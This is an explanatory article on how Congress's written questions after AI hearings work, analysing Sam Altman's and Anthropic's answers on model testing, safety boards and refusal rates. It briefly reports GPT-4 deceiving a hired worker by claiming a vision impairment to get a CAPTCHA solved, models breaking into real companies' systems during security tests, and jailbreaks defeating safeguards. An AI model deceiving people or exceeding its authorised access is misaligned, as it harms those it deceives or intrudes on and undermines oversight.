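# Written answers to Congress after hearings on AI

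## How written questions after a hearing work

A question for the record (QFR) is a question that a member of the United States Congress sends to a witness after a committee hearing, to be answered in writing. Members of both chambers send QFRs to witnesses including cabinet officials, professors and company executives. The answers are normally published in the official hearing record, along with the transcript, the witnesses' prepared statements and other material the committee accepts. Since 2023, witnesses have included leaders of the companies that build the most capable AI models. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, have both answered QFRs about how their companies test models and what dangers they have found.

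Members send written questions because hearings are short. The Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation's *Winning the AI Race* (2025) records a hearing on 8 May 2025 that lasted three hours and eleven minutes, with four witnesses and 22 senators present. That is less than nine minutes per senator, including opening statements. Nine senators later sent written questions to Altman, one of the witnesses. Three of them (Roger Wicker, Marsha Blackburn and Tammy Baldwin) are not on the list of those present, so members can also question a witness in writing without attending the hearing.

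### From invitation to answer

Private witnesses usually testify by invitation. Senate committee staff first ask informally, and the chair then sends a formal letter, according to the preparation guide in the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026) series. House committees send similar letters. In November 2025, the House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asking him to testify.

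The written stage begins as the hearing closes. Ted Cruz, chairing the Commerce hearing, gave senators a week, until 15 May, to submit questions and witnesses two more weeks, until 29 May, to respond. Other chairs set fewer deadlines. When Clark testified to the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party on 25 June 2025, the chair said only that questions were due in a week (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025).

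Staff draft most of the written questions. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Hearings in the U.S. Senate* (2010), committee staff may write additional questions for the witnesses after a hearing, while they start preparing the transcript for print. Advocates can also suggest questions, and ResearchAmerica's *Questions for the Record (QFRs)* (2026), a short guide from a group that lobbies for medical research, encourages them to do so on topics the hearing didn't cover. The committee then compiles the questions, and a clerk sends them to the witnesses, who typically have two to four weeks to reply.

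At a company, policy staff and lawyers usually prepare the answers, which go back to Congress under the witness's name. The prose tends to sound as if staff and lawyers wrote it. Clark's answers, for example, use "we" where a person speaking would use "I", and read as the company's position.

Actual response times vary a good deal:

- Altman (2023), in *Questions for the Record*, replied on 22 June to questions from a Senate Judiciary subcommittee hearing of 16 May, 37 days after he testified.
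- Clark (2025), in *Questions for the Record*, replied on 10 September, 77 days after the June hearing.
- Torney (2025), in *Questions for the Record*, replied 28 days after the Senate Judiciary Committee sent the questions. Robbie Torney works at Common Sense Media, a nonprofit that assesses the risks of AI products to children.
- Khan (2024), in *FTC Chair Khan's Responses to Additional Questions for the Record*, took 63 days from the hearing. Lina Khan then chaired the Federal Trade Commission, so slowness is not peculiar to AI companies.

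These response times aren't all measured from the same date. Torney's document gives the date the questions were sent, but the other three can only be timed from the hearing, so some of Clark's 77 days may have passed before the committee sent him its questions. Altman's 2025 answers are undated, but he refers in them to an OpenAI announcement of 5 May as "earlier this month". They were therefore apparently written in May, which suggests that OpenAI was working to Cruz's deadline.

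A company may release a new model every few months, so a delayed answer can describe a product that is no longer the latest. But the delay also let Clark comment on a chip-export decision that the government made after the hearing.

### Where the answers end up

Senate committees must post a transcript or recording of a public meeting within 21 business days, but no such rule covers written answers. According to the guide to witness testimony in the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026) series, committees are authorized to publish their hearings and usually do, and they may include responses to follow-up questions.

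Answers can appear on the committee's website, on congress.gov, or in the printed volume, which the Government Publishing Office puts online at govinfo.gov. Altman's 2023 answers and Torney's are on the Judiciary Committee's site. Clark's are on congress.gov, in a file named with a committee code, a date and "QFR001". In the transcript of his hearing, the words "The information follows" appear after the chair's call for questions, but the adjournment comes next, with no answers in between. Khan's answers are also on congress.gov, but their file name marks them as a witness statement, so a search of file names for "QFR" would miss them.

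The printed volume is the most complete source but the slowest to appear. The pages of the Commerce Committee's volume have a production stamp of 25 August 2025, about three and a half months after the hearing. The Senate Judiciary Committee took longer. *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), its volume for Altman's May 2023 hearing, has an imprint of the following year. *Oversight of A.I.* (2025), its volume for a 12 September 2023 hearing with witnesses from Microsoft and the chipmaker Nvidia, has a 2025 imprint, more than fifteen months after the hearing.

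The Government Publishing Office's plain-text versions of both Judiciary volumes also omit the written answers. The answers are in the appended pages, which are images, so the plain text replaces them with a notice that graphics are not available. Searching it for a phrase from Altman's answers therefore finds nothing, though the contents page lists them at pages 95 to 105. They are easy to miss even in the full volume, where they fill eleven of more than 1,480 pages. Altman also enclosed OpenAI's safety report on its GPT-4 model in reply to a question from Senator John Kennedy, but the contents page lists it only as "Attachment", under a different senator's name.

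Committees differ in whether they publish written questions and answers. According to the Senate Agriculture Committee's *Hearing Transcripts* page, published transcripts include senators' written questions and the responses. The House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform (2025) listed questions for the record in its volume for a June 2025 AI hearing but did not print them, noting that they might be available on request. The U.S. House of Representatives volume for another AI hearing, in September 2025, also lists them among additional documents without printing the text.

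Altman's 2023 answers named the artist Tim Boucher as an example of creative work with AI. Boucher discovered this by chance, and wrote on a personal blog of noticing the reference "only much later".

### Oaths, false statements and refusals

Perjury requires an oath, and many witnesses never take one. According to the Congressional Research Service, any senator may administer an oath, but most committees rarely ask for one at legislative hearings; oaths are more common at investigative and confirmation hearings. The Judiciary Committee swears in its witnesses by custom, and Richard Blumenthal did so at both of the 2023 hearings described above, which he chaired. Altman therefore testified under oath to that committee, but the transcript of his 2025 Commerce Committee hearing shows no oath before his opening statement.

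Written answers come weeks later, and witnesses usually don't swear to them. Clark's contain no declaration under penalty of perjury, and Altman's 2023 answers open as an ordinary letter to the hearing clerk. The federal perjury statute (18 U.S.C. 1621) covers a written statement if the author has sworn that it is true or has signed it "under penalty of perjury". A prosecutor might argue that the oath Altman took in May 2023 carried over to the answers he sent in June, but that would be a hard case to make. An unsworn written answer is probably outside the perjury law.

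Under the false-statements law, 18 U.S.C. 1001, it is a crime to knowingly and willfully make a materially false statement to the federal government, in speech or in writing, even without an oath. The penalty is up to five years in prison. For statements to Congress, subsection (c) limits the offence to administrative business, such as claims for payment, and "any investigation or review" that a committee or another congressional body conducts under its authority and the rules of its chamber.

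A false statement in an unsworn letter can break this law. Michael Cohen, formerly Donald Trump's lawyer, pleaded guilty under it in 2018 over a letter to two congressional committees that were investigating Russian interference in the 2016 election. It is less clear whether the law covers answers sent after a hearing about possible legislation. The law's term "review" is broad, and the Judiciary subcommittee called its 2023 series "Oversight of A.I." But Blumenthal said when he opened the series that its purpose was to write the rules of AI, and a defence lawyer would call that legislating. A careful witness would assume that the law applies, though it might not be enforced.

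These laws punish false answers, but an answer can be true and still useless. The Supreme Court held in *Bronston v. United States* (1973) that a witness who gives a literally true but unresponsive answer does not commit perjury, even if the witness means to mislead. The questioner has to notice and ask again, which a senator can do within seconds at a hearing but usually has no chance to do with a written question.

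ResearchAmerica overstates the law for witnesses outside government when it describes them as having to provide precise answers. The criminal contempt statute (2 U.S.C. 192) applies to a person who defaults on a summons from either chamber, or who appears and then refuses to answer a pertinent question. That wording fits a refusal in the hearing room much better than a missed deadline for written answers. A committee that wanted to force a reply would issue a subpoena, and a contempt prosecution would then normally need a vote of the full chamber and a willing federal prosecutor. Agency heads have a reason to respond without a subpoena because Congress sets their budgets. Companies face mostly reputational pressure, and they also want to stay on good terms with people who may regulate them.

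### Compared with other channels

Congress and the public also learn about AI models from what companies publish voluntarily. The usual document is a system card, a developer's report on how it tested a model, what risks it found and what it did about them. Much of the testing is red teaming, in which testers look for a model's weaknesses by trying to make it behave badly. Developers also run dangerous-capability evaluations, which test whether a model can help with serious harm, such as making a biological weapon. A related measure is the refusal rate, the share of test requests that a model declines to answer.

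The government does some testing of its own through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025, so both names appear in answers from that year. Clark told the House committee that CAISI can test Anthropic's models for dangerous capabilities before and after release under a voluntary agreement from August 2024.

| Channel | Who picks the question | Room for the answer | What a false answer risks |
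|---|---|---|---|
| Spoken answer | Members at the hearing | A few minutes, shared with the questioner | Perjury if under oath; the false-statements law if the hearing is part of an investigation or review |
| Prepared statement | The witness | Seldom limited | The false-statements law, on the same condition; perjury if the witness swears to it |
| Answer to a QFR | Committee members, present or not | Pages, and weeks to write them | The false-statements law, on the same condition; perjury only with a sworn or equivalent declaration |
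| Reply to a members' letter | The members who sign | Pages, by a date the members choose | Mainly reputation, unless a committee's authority stands behind the letter |
| System card | The company | As long as the company likes | Consumer-protection, securities and state law |

Senators can ask follow-up questions about spoken answers. But spoken answers are a poor way to get figures, because an executive can truthfully say that the number is not at hand, and because some committees limit each senator to five minutes per witness in the first round. A prepared statement has room for figures, but the witness decides which ones to include. Altman's prepared statement for the Commerce hearing fills about two printed pages, while the written answers to the nine senators fill roughly ten.

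A system card is far more detailed than any of these answers. The GPT-4 report that Altman enclosed takes up about 60 pages of the 2023 volume, more than five times the length of the answers themselves. A committee that wants a general account of how a company tests its models can find it in the system card. A QFR is more useful for asking about what the company left out, such as the result of a test that the card mentions without a score, or the threshold at which the company would have held a model back. Since January 2026, California has barred developers of frontier models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from those models. The wording of that ban is not confined to published safety reports, so the legal exposure for false statements in a system card and in a QFR answer may be more similar than it appears.

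Letters are the closest alternative to QFRs. On 10 August 2026, 22 House members wrote to Anthropic about three incidents in which its models had broken into real companies' systems during security tests. The letter (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026) has 17 numbered questions, most with several parts, and some are more technical than usual for a QFR. The members asked for the task prompts and scoring incentives the models had received, and for their reasoning traces, the text a model writes before it acts. They gave Anthropic two weeks, and Anthropic replied on the last day, faster than any of the four dated QFR responses above.

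Anthropic replied quickly, but Greg Casar, the Texas Democrat who led the letter, wrote back on 2 September that the company had failed to fully answer a majority of the questions. Casar (2026) listed the gaps and asked for full responses by 15 September. Anyone who sends a QFR can also follow up publicly, but the QFR procedure does not include this step. A letter from individual members carries no subpoena power and has no guaranteed place in a hearing record. A footnote in Casar's follow-up links to Anthropic's reply on a file-sharing site.

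Members of Congress also don't need permission to send a letter, whereas a QFR requires a hearing, and the majority party controls the hearing schedule. In most Senate committees, the minority can call its own witnesses on at least one day of a hearing, but only after the chair has called the hearing. On the same day as the letter to Anthropic, Rep. Casar's office issued another to House Speaker Mike Johnson, asking for open hearings with the chief executives of the largest AI companies.

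## Sam Altman's answers in 2023 and 2025

Altman's first set of written answers, from June 2023, covered ten questions from four members of the Senate Judiciary Committee. Thom Tillis and Richard Blumenthal asked four of them, about copyright and creative work. John Kennedy and Dick Durbin asked the other six, about regulation, liability, children's mental health and testing.

Kennedy's written questions about testing followed from Altman's spoken testimony. In the transcript from the Senate Committee on the Judiciary, Altman opposes a six-month pause in AI development. He says the important things are instead audits, red teaming and safety standards that a model has to pass, and that OpenAI used its own standards for the release of GPT-4. Kennedy asked for a list of the dangerous-capability evaluations OpenAI used and a "specific list" of the tests a model had to pass before release.

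### How OpenAI decided on releases in 2023

Altman described to Kennedy, in about 370 words, how the company made the decision, but did not list tests to pass. He called his description a snapshot of a process that was still changing.

A completely new model went through extensive testing, and a small change to an existing model went through some of the same tests. A model also went to a "safety board" if it was likely to be much more capable than anything OpenAI had released, often because the company had used far more computing power to train it. The board analysed the model's technical and social effects further, or told employees to do so. Models comparable to existing ones did not go to the board, though OpenAI might still evaluate them.

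OpenAI also had two ways of deciding that a model was safe enough. For some risks it set a numerical target, such as a minimum refusal rate in a risk category or similar performance across different types of input. For others, staff judged whether their understanding of the risk, from red teaming and outside experts, had "converged" on a stable view that the model was sufficiently safe and the safeguards were adequate.

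This is a useful account of how a leading AI company made release decisions, but an outsider could not have checked much of it. Altman gave no percentages and didn't say which risks had targets, who sat on the board, whether the board could block a release, or who made the final decision. "Converged" is especially hard to verify because the people running the process also judge when it has happened. In his prepared statement for the same hearing, *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) did report that GPT-4 refused requests for disallowed content more than 99% of the time, but that result didn't answer Kennedy's question about what a model needed to score.

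OpenAI (2023) gave some of the missing details in an October update for the UK's AI safety summit. It described a Deployment Safety Board that it ran jointly with Microsoft, its largest investor. The board had to approve either company's release of any model above a certain capability threshold, and GPT-4 was the first such model. Microsoft's *2023 UK AI Safety Summit Response* (2023) adds that the two companies had set up the board's processes in 2021 and defined the thresholds together. This is almost certainly the board that Altman described to Kennedy, but he had not mentioned Microsoft, so a senator reading his answer would have taken it for an internal OpenAI body.

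In December 2023 OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework, a policy on severe risks from its models. Within the previous six months, Altman had told Kennedy that the company intended to share more. Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023) reported that OpenAI would score each risk as low, medium, high or critical, and release only models that scored medium or below once safeguards were in place. The Star's *OpenAI outlines AI safety plan, allowing board to reverse decisions* (2023) reported that executives would make the decisions and the board could reverse them.

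Helen Toner, who left OpenAI's board in November 2023, has disputed how well the earlier process worked. She accused Altman of giving directors inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes, according to the South China Morning Post's *Former OpenAI director details ousting of CEO Sam Altman*. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal, says that in the winter of 2022 Altman told directors that the joint board with Microsoft had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. Toner later learned that it had approved only one. OpenAI responded to Toner by citing an independent review, which had concluded that the directors did not dismiss Altman over concerns about product safety or security (Fortune, 2024). That conclusion doesn't establish whether the directors received accurate information, and neither does Altman's answer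 to Kennedy, in which he named no model that the safety board had reviewed and no decision it had made.

### The enclosed system card

When Kennedy asked for a list of dangerous-capability evaluations, Altman referred him to the pages on risks, evaluations and safeguards in OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, which was enclosed with the answers. OpenAI had published the card in March 2023, so enclosing it added it to the Senate's record but gave the public no new information.

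The list on the page Altman cited has twelve entries, but they are risks, not tests. They include made-up facts (usually called hallucinations), weapons proliferation, cybersecurity and economic impacts. The tests come in the pages that follow, and some of the findings are quite specific:

- **Weapons.** Red teamers researched a set of questions with GPT-4 and with ordinary search engines. GPT-4 shortened the work, in some cases by several hours, without loss of accuracy. OpenAI thought this would most help people without formal scientific training. But the model's output was often too vague to use, and longer answers were more likely to contain errors.
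- **Hacking.** GPT-4 could explain some software vulnerabilities but was poor at building attacks that exploited them. It could draft realistic phishing messages if it had background knowledge about the target.
- **Acting independently.** The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an outside research group, tested whether GPT-4 could copy itself and acquire resources without human help. ARC found it ineffective at this. During one task, though, the model persuaded a hired worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out bots, by pretending to have a vision impairment.

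OpenAI acknowledged in the card that ARC's test had limits. ARC did not have the final version of GPT-4, which had improvements relevant to the task, and could not fine-tune the model (train it further) for the task. ARC would need to test the final version and fine-tune it before anyone could make "a reliable judgement" about the released model. Altman's prepared statement mentions the test but not its result or these limits, so a senator could learn of them only by reading the enclosed card.

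### Licensing, and an answer used twice

Kennedy also asked what Congress should consider when writing AI laws, and Durbin asked which "specific guardrails and/or regulations" Altman supported. Altman gave both senators an identical five-paragraph answer. He wrote that OpenAI supported registration, disclosure and licensing requirements for future generations of the most capable models. To get a licence, a company might have to assess a model's risks before release and adopt state-of-the-art security. He left open how to define the models covered and how to avoid burdening smaller firms.

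Altman had already suggested licensing or registration above a threshold of capability in his prepared statement. In the same passage, he proposed that companies make voluntary commitments on pre-release testing even before new laws took effect. OpenAI and other companies made such commitments at the White House the following month, and the commitments came up again in 2025.

### Four exchanges from 2025

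The nine senators who wrote to Altman after the 2025 Commerce Committee hearing asked 49 questions. That count includes five that are unnumbered in the printed volume but excludes six lettered follow-ups. Brian Schatz of Hawaii sent 20 and Edward Markey of Massachusetts sent 13. Eleven questions were about energy and data centres. Others covered jobs, copyright, science funding, the United Arab Emirates and OpenAI's corporate restructuring.

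**Superhuman persuasion.** Roger Wicker, a Mississippi Republican, reminded Altman of his prediction that AI would become superhuman at persuasion well before general intelligence. Wicker asked how to prevent this, whether to ban it, and what OpenAI was doing about it in its own systems. Altman did not mention persuasion in his reply, which appears in the volume from the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. He wrote that OpenAI's tools enable the freedom to learn, create and innovate, that its systems have "robust guardrails", and that it designs its models not to have an agenda. He referred Wicker to the Model Spec, OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave, for details. Wicker had introduced the question with a passage about left-wing bias in AI, and Altman's reply fits that passage better than it fits the question.

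Altman didn't tell Wicker about a directly relevant change in how OpenAI handled the risk of persuasion. In February 2025, OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* listed persuasion among the risks that the company evaluated under its Preparedness Framework. OpenAI revised the framework in April, three weeks before the hearing, and stopped tracking persuasion there. It left the risk to other policies, including the Model Spec, which may be why Altman cited that document. OpenAI's newer *Frontier Governance Framework*, written with California and European Union law in mind, covers a closely related risk, harmful manipulation.

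**Energy used in training.** Markey asked how many gigawatt-hours OpenAI estimated it had used to train GPT-4.1 and any new models. Altman replied with two paragraphs about improving efficiency and supporting open benchmarks, but gave no figure and no reason for withholding one. OpenAI may have had a commercial reason, since competitors could use an energy figure to estimate how much computing power went into a model. But Markey had asked only for an estimate, and Altman could have said that the number was confidential. Altman was more direct when Markey asked about backup diesel generators, saying that OpenAI wasn't currently using any.

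In two nearly identical consecutive questions, Schatz asked whether OpenAI maintained the voluntary commitments it had made under the Biden administration and the Frontier AI Safety Commitments it had made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Altman wrote that OpenAI "remains committed to fulfilling" the Seoul commitments and linked to the February update as evidence. He did not say whether OpenAI maintained the Biden-era commitments, writing only that it continued to prioritize "the safe, secure, and transparent development and use of AI technology".

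OpenAI probably had not abandoned the Biden commitments. The February update doesn't name them, but it lists the system cards that OpenAI had released since signing "the voluntary commitments". That phrase seems to refer to the White House commitments of July 2023, because the first card listed, for the image generator DALL·E 3, was published before either of the summits that the update covers. Schatz also asked whether each set of commitments would survive OpenAI's conversion of its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, which must weigh a public purpose alongside profit. Altman gave general assurances both times, so even his clear answer on Seoul did not explicitly cover the new structure.

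The February update also included an outdated rule that only models scoring medium or below after safeguards could be released. The April revision had replaced that rule and allowed OpenAI to release models with "High" capability if the safeguards reduced the risk enough.

**The board's role in testing.** Schatz asked whether Altman agreed that ensuring thorough testing before release was one of the board's core responsibilities. Altman didn't say whether he agreed. He wrote that OpenAI tests extensively, that details were on its website, and that the board had formed an independent Safety and Security Committee in 2024. Company leaders brief the committee on safety evaluations, and it "exercises oversight over major model releases". This partial answer omits the committee's main power, which is to delay a release until safety concerns are resolved, according to the February update. Altman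 also didn't mention that he had initially led the committee himself. Fortune (2024) reported that September on the committee's new membership, with Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University as chair.

### What changed between the two sets

| | June 2023 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Senators asking | 4 | 9 |
| Questions | 10 | 49 |
| About harms from AI and how to prevent them | 6 | 14 |
| About how OpenAI tests models before release | 2 | 1 |
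| Printed pages | 11 | About 10 |
| Safety documents printed with the answers | The GPT-4 system card | None, but one web address |

The third row depends on judgement. The 2023 figure includes questions on regulation, liability and child safety. The 2025 figure includes misuse, cybersecurity and the testing workforce, but leaves out two borderline questions on medical privacy and the reliability of AI-generated science. With or without those two, safety's share of the questions fell from 60% to about 30%, while the number of safety questions more than doubled. Senators remained interested in safety, but in 2025 none asked for a list of OpenAI's tests, a passing score or a test result.

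The answers also became less specific. In two questions, Markey cited reports that hallucinations were getting worse, and in the second he asked what OpenAI was doing "to address this issue". Altman replied in one sentence, mostly repeated from his previous answer, that the company had usage policies designed to protect against potential harms. Usage policies set out what customers may do with a model, and don't stop it from making things up. In the system card Altman had enclosed two years earlier, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored 19 percentage points higher than its predecessor at avoiding one kind of hallucination and 29 points higher at avoiding another.

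The 2025 answers contain almost no new information about safety. The 2023 answers are better mainly because one of them describes release decisions. They also repeat passages, and without that answer and the enclosure they would look much more like the 2025 answers.

### Why the later answers said less

The wording of the questions probably explains much of the difference. Kennedy didn't quite get the lists he asked for, but his request was hard to meet with general assurances. Many of the 2025 questions asked whether Altman agreed with something or what steps the company was taking, and a statement of principle can pass as an answer to either. But wording doesn't explain all four exchanges, because Markey's energy question was very precise and Schatz's question about the Biden commitments needed only a yes or a no.

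If OpenAI met the committee's deadline in 2025, it answered 49 questions within three weeks of the hearing, compared with ten in 37 days in 2023. The time pressure could explain short and repetitive answers, but it can't explain the reply on the Biden commitments, because "yes" would have been quicker to write.

By 2025 Altman also had much more published material to cite. The February update lists system cards for six products released since the commitments, and the Preparedness Framework and the Model Spec were public. It's reasonable not to copy all this into a letter, but in 2023 Altman enclosed the document and gave page numbers, whereas in 2025 he mostly referred senators to "our website" or "extensive public documentation". One answer on the restructuring refers to "this recent statement", but the printed volume gives no address for it.

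Legal caution is a plausible explanation, but the answers contain no direct evidence of it. Altman did warn Durbin in 2023 that badly designed liability rules could lead AI companies to disclose less about risks. But a false answer was, if anything, riskier in 2023, when Altman had testified under oath. If lawyers became more cautious, lawsuits are a more likely reason than the rules for congressional testimony.

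The best evidence for a political explanation is that the same senator asked Altman two nearly identical questions about commitments, and he avoided a direct answer only when the question named Biden. Ted Cruz had opened the hearing by attacking Biden's AI policy and saying that many in the industry had "foolishly" supported such paternalism. A company that wanted to stay on good terms with the new majority had an obvious reason not to reaffirm a Biden-era pledge in writing. A more innocent possibility is that OpenAI had a recent progress report on Seoul to link to and nothing similar for the White House commitments. Altman also praised the US AI Safety Institute, another Biden-era creation, in several answers, although he described its work in terms of national security and competitiveness. Politics probably affected the answer on the Biden commitments, but there is much less reason to think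 it explains the missing energy figure or the sentence on hallucinations.

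## Anthropic's testimony in 2023 and written answers in 2025

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, testified to Blumenthal's Judiciary subcommittee on 25 July 2023, ten weeks after Altman. Blumenthal kept the record open for two weeks in case senators had written questions, and said he might have some himself. But the record contains no written answers by Amodei.

The contents page of the Senate Judiciary Committee's published volume shows a witness list, three prepared statements and a newspaper article as additional material. These five items appear to fill the appendix, which runs from page 39 to page 88. Amodei's six-page statement, for instance, ends on the page before the next witness's begins. The committee's web page for the hearing offers only the three statements and the published volume. The committee did list written answers in its volume for the September hearing, so most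 likely nobody sent Amodei written questions.

### Amodei's prepared statement

The technical detail is in the statement Amodei submitted before speaking. Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, sorted the risks of AI by how soon he expected them:

- **Short-term risks** were already present or about to be, and included bias, loss of privacy and misinformation.
- **Medium-term risks** were two to three years away. By then, models might be good enough at science and engineering for people to misuse them for large-scale destruction, particularly through biology.
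- **Long-term risks** would come from systems that act with more and more autonomy and are hard to control. At the extreme, such a system might threaten humanity as a whole.

Amodei asked the senators to focus on the medium-term risks. His timetable for them rested on the pace of progress, which he estimated roughly by multiplying three quantities. The number of chips used to train a model was growing two to five times a year, chip speed was doubling every one to two years, and the efficiency of the algorithms was doubling every year. Together these imply growth of roughly 6 to 20 times a year, a wide range that becomes about 30 to 400 times over two years. Amodei didn't explain how this growth turns into skill at biology.

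Amodei had some direct evidence on biology. Anthropic and outside biosecurity experts had spent six months studying whether AI models could supply the specialised knowledge that some steps in making a biological weapon require, and that people can't find on Google or in textbooks. The models could fill in some of these steps, but "incompletely and unreliably". Extrapolating from this, he saw a substantial risk that models would be able to fill in all the missing steps within two to three years, unless developers added safeguards. Later in the hearing he put the date at 2025 or 2026, with some chance of 2024.

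Amodei described the study only "at a very coarse level of detail" and offered senators a private briefing. He had good reason to be careful, since a list of the steps a model can help with would be useful to an attacker. But a written question could have asked how many experts took part, how they scored the models, and whether they compared the models' help with what a person could do using a search engine. The answers would have been of little use to an attacker. It could also have asked how well the safeguards worked. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had trained its models to be less likely to answer harmful biology requests and had built systems to catch users who broke its rules, but he gave no figures from before and after these measures.

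Blumenthal came close to raising these points near the end of the hearing. He said that Anthropic had used leading experts, while he understood that another company had used graduate students for the same job, and asked whether the law should set qualifications for testers. Amodei agreed in spirit and said the key in biology had been to have world experts and "to zero in on a few things". Blumenthal didn't ask what those things were and moved on to open-source models.

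Amodei also left two simpler questions open. Josh Hawley asked how much of Anthropic Google owned, and Amodei guessed "low double digits" but said he would need to follow up. When Hawley asked about the pay and location of contract workers, Amodei gave approximate figures and said he would have to talk to Hawley directly about exact numbers. The hearing record contains neither follow-up.

### Jack Clark's answers to the House

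In September 2025, Clark gave written answers to seven questions from two Democrats. Seth Moulton of Massachusetts asked two, about international norms for military AI. Haley Stevens of Michigan asked five, about the Chinese company DeepSeek, government testing, chip exports, open-source models and the government's own use of AI.

Much of what Clark wrote is policy advocacy. He asked Congress to tighten export controls on chips, authorize CAISI permanently and make it easier for agencies to buy AI services, which Anthropic sells. He also left parts of some questions unanswered. When Stevens asked how to stop AI developers from gaming the government's tests, Clark wrote about hiring experts and giving them classified computing facilities but did not address gaming. When she asked whether Congress should consider guardrails or licensing for open-source models, he called for more government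 testing and took no position on licensing.

The exception is the answer to Stevens's first question, which includes test results. She wrote that DeepSeek's R1 model had answered questions about biological weapons "with minimal refusal" in Anthropic's tests, while American models like Claude "consistently refuse those same requests". She asked how urgent the threat was and what Congress should do.

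Clark reported a test of R1-0528, the version of R1 that DeepSeek released in May 2025. Anthropic had given it 24 expert-level questions about biological weapons that specialists rated as "concerning". R1-0528 refused 4 of them, and two Claude 4 models, which Clark didn't name individually, refused 13 and 12.

| Model | Refusals | Refusal rate | p-value against R1-0528, independent samples | Possible p-values, paired test |
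|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-0528 | 4 of 24 | 17% | – | – |
| One Claude 4 model | 13 of 24 | 54% | 0.015 | 0.004 to 0.049 |
| Another Claude 4 model | 12 of 24 | 50% | 0.030 | 0.008 to 0.077 |

Claude refused these questions about half the time, roughly three times as often as R1-0528. Clark gave the counts without percentages and didn't tell Stevens that she was wrong to assume Claude consistently refused, so a hurried reader could easily miss it. Claude may well refuse more often when requests are openly malicious, which is how Stevens had described the prompts. It's also not obvious that a model should refuse all 24 questions, since a vaccine researcher might have a legitimate reason to ask some of them. Clark didn't say what refusal rate Anthropic was aiming for.

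In the same answer, Clark wrote that Anthropic's evaluations had found that the R1 models "did not possess capabilities that would create materially new national security risks". This finding affects how to read the refusal figures, because a model that answers dangerous questions is much less worrying if its answers don't help people much. It is also the closest the letter comes to a reply on urgency, and it suggests that the threat from R1 itself was not very urgent. Three questions later, Clark cited the same testing as showing that R1-0528 responded "freely" to harmful questions about biological weapons production, without repeating the qualification.

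Stevens had asked only about DeepSeek, and Clark did not say whether Claude's own capabilities created new risks. That would have been an obvious follow-up question, because Clark also wrote that DeepSeek's R1-0528 was generally behind the Claude 4 models in cybersecurity and well behind Claude in software engineering.

### How far to trust the refusal figures

The difference between the models is probably real, at least for these questions. The first set of p-values in the table comes from Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts. Each is the probability of a gap at least this large if the two models were equally likely to refuse. Both are below 0.05, the usual cut-off.

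But that test assumes the models answered separate samples of questions, and here they presumably all answered the same 24. A paired test would suit this better, because it uses only the questions where one model refused and the other didn't. It requires the result for each question, which Clark did not give, so the table shows the range of possible results. The p-values are lowest if Claude refused all four of the questions that R1-0528 refused, and highest if it refused none of them, in which case the gap with one of the Claude models would not be statistically significant at the usual cut-off.

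The rates are imprecise. With 24 questions, a 95% confidence interval for R1-0528's refusal rate runs from about 7% to 36%. Models can also respond differently when asked the same question twice, and Clark didn't say how many times Anthropic asked each one.

A bigger problem is that an outsider can't check how Anthropic chose the questions or what counted as a refusal. Publishing the questions in full would be unwise, but Clark could have described the categories, the scoring rules and the size of the pool from which the 24 questions came. He also did not say whether the Claude models had all the safeguards of the public versions.

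Anthropic also had an interest in the result. It was testing a competitor, and after giving the figures, Clark asked Congress to keep DeepSeek from getting the computing infrastructure it needed to overtake American developers. That interest is a reason for caution about the comparison, but it makes two parts of the answer more believable. A company trying only to make DeepSeek look dangerous would have had little reason to write that DeepSeek's models posed no materially new risk, or to disclose that Claude answered about half the questions.

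### The government's tests of Chinese models

CAISI published its own evaluation of DeepSeek's models on 30 September 2025, twenty days after Clark's answers. NIST, which houses CAISI, summarized the results in *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. According to the summary, DeepSeek's R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak (a way of phrasing a request to get around a model's safeguards), compared with 8% for the American models.

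CAISI's result supports Clark's general point that R1-0528 had weaker safeguards, and it shows a much wider gap than Anthropic's test. It doesn't confirm the refusal rates, because CAISI used a jailbreak and the 94% covers malicious requests in general, not just biology. CAISI isn't neutral either, and its summary quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick saying that "American AI dominates". But it had no product to sell, and it tested models from OpenAI as well as Anthropic.

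A closer match for the biology test came later, in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), which covered a different company's model. CAISI reported that GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models it had tested, but much more often than the American ones. CAISI also kept its questions private, but it explained that it had measured whether a model complied and how much relevant detail it gave, not whether the answers were accurate. It also stated that the American models had their public safeguards switched on. A company could give Congress this much information about a biology test without publishing any of the questions.

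CAISI also pointed out a limit on all such comparisons. Anyone can download and run an open-weight model such as GLM-5.2 or DeepSeek's R1, and people who do so can remove its tendency to refuse. Even if R1-0528 had refused all 24 questions, a determined user could have got around this. In the long run, what an open-weight model can do matters more than how often it refuses.

Refusal rates also change quickly. FAR.AI, a research organisation that tests AI safeguards, reported in *Security Stress Test* that DeepSeek's later V4 Pro model refused every harmful request when asked directly, although its safeguards were still easy to defeat.

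### Six months behind

Clark also wrote that R1, released in January 2025, had "temporarily" cut the American lead from 18 months to 6, and that R1-0528 was about six months behind in most areas Anthropic tested. The lead was about six months in both cases, so these figures don't show it growing again. To support the claim that DeepSeek was slipping, Clark instead wrote that it had reportedly delayed a new model after failing to train it on Chinese chips, and had not released "another major model" since R1. But DeepSeek had released V3.1 in August, and NIST called it the best DeepSeek model in CAISI's evaluation. Clark's statement is accurate only if V3.1 doesn't count as a major model.

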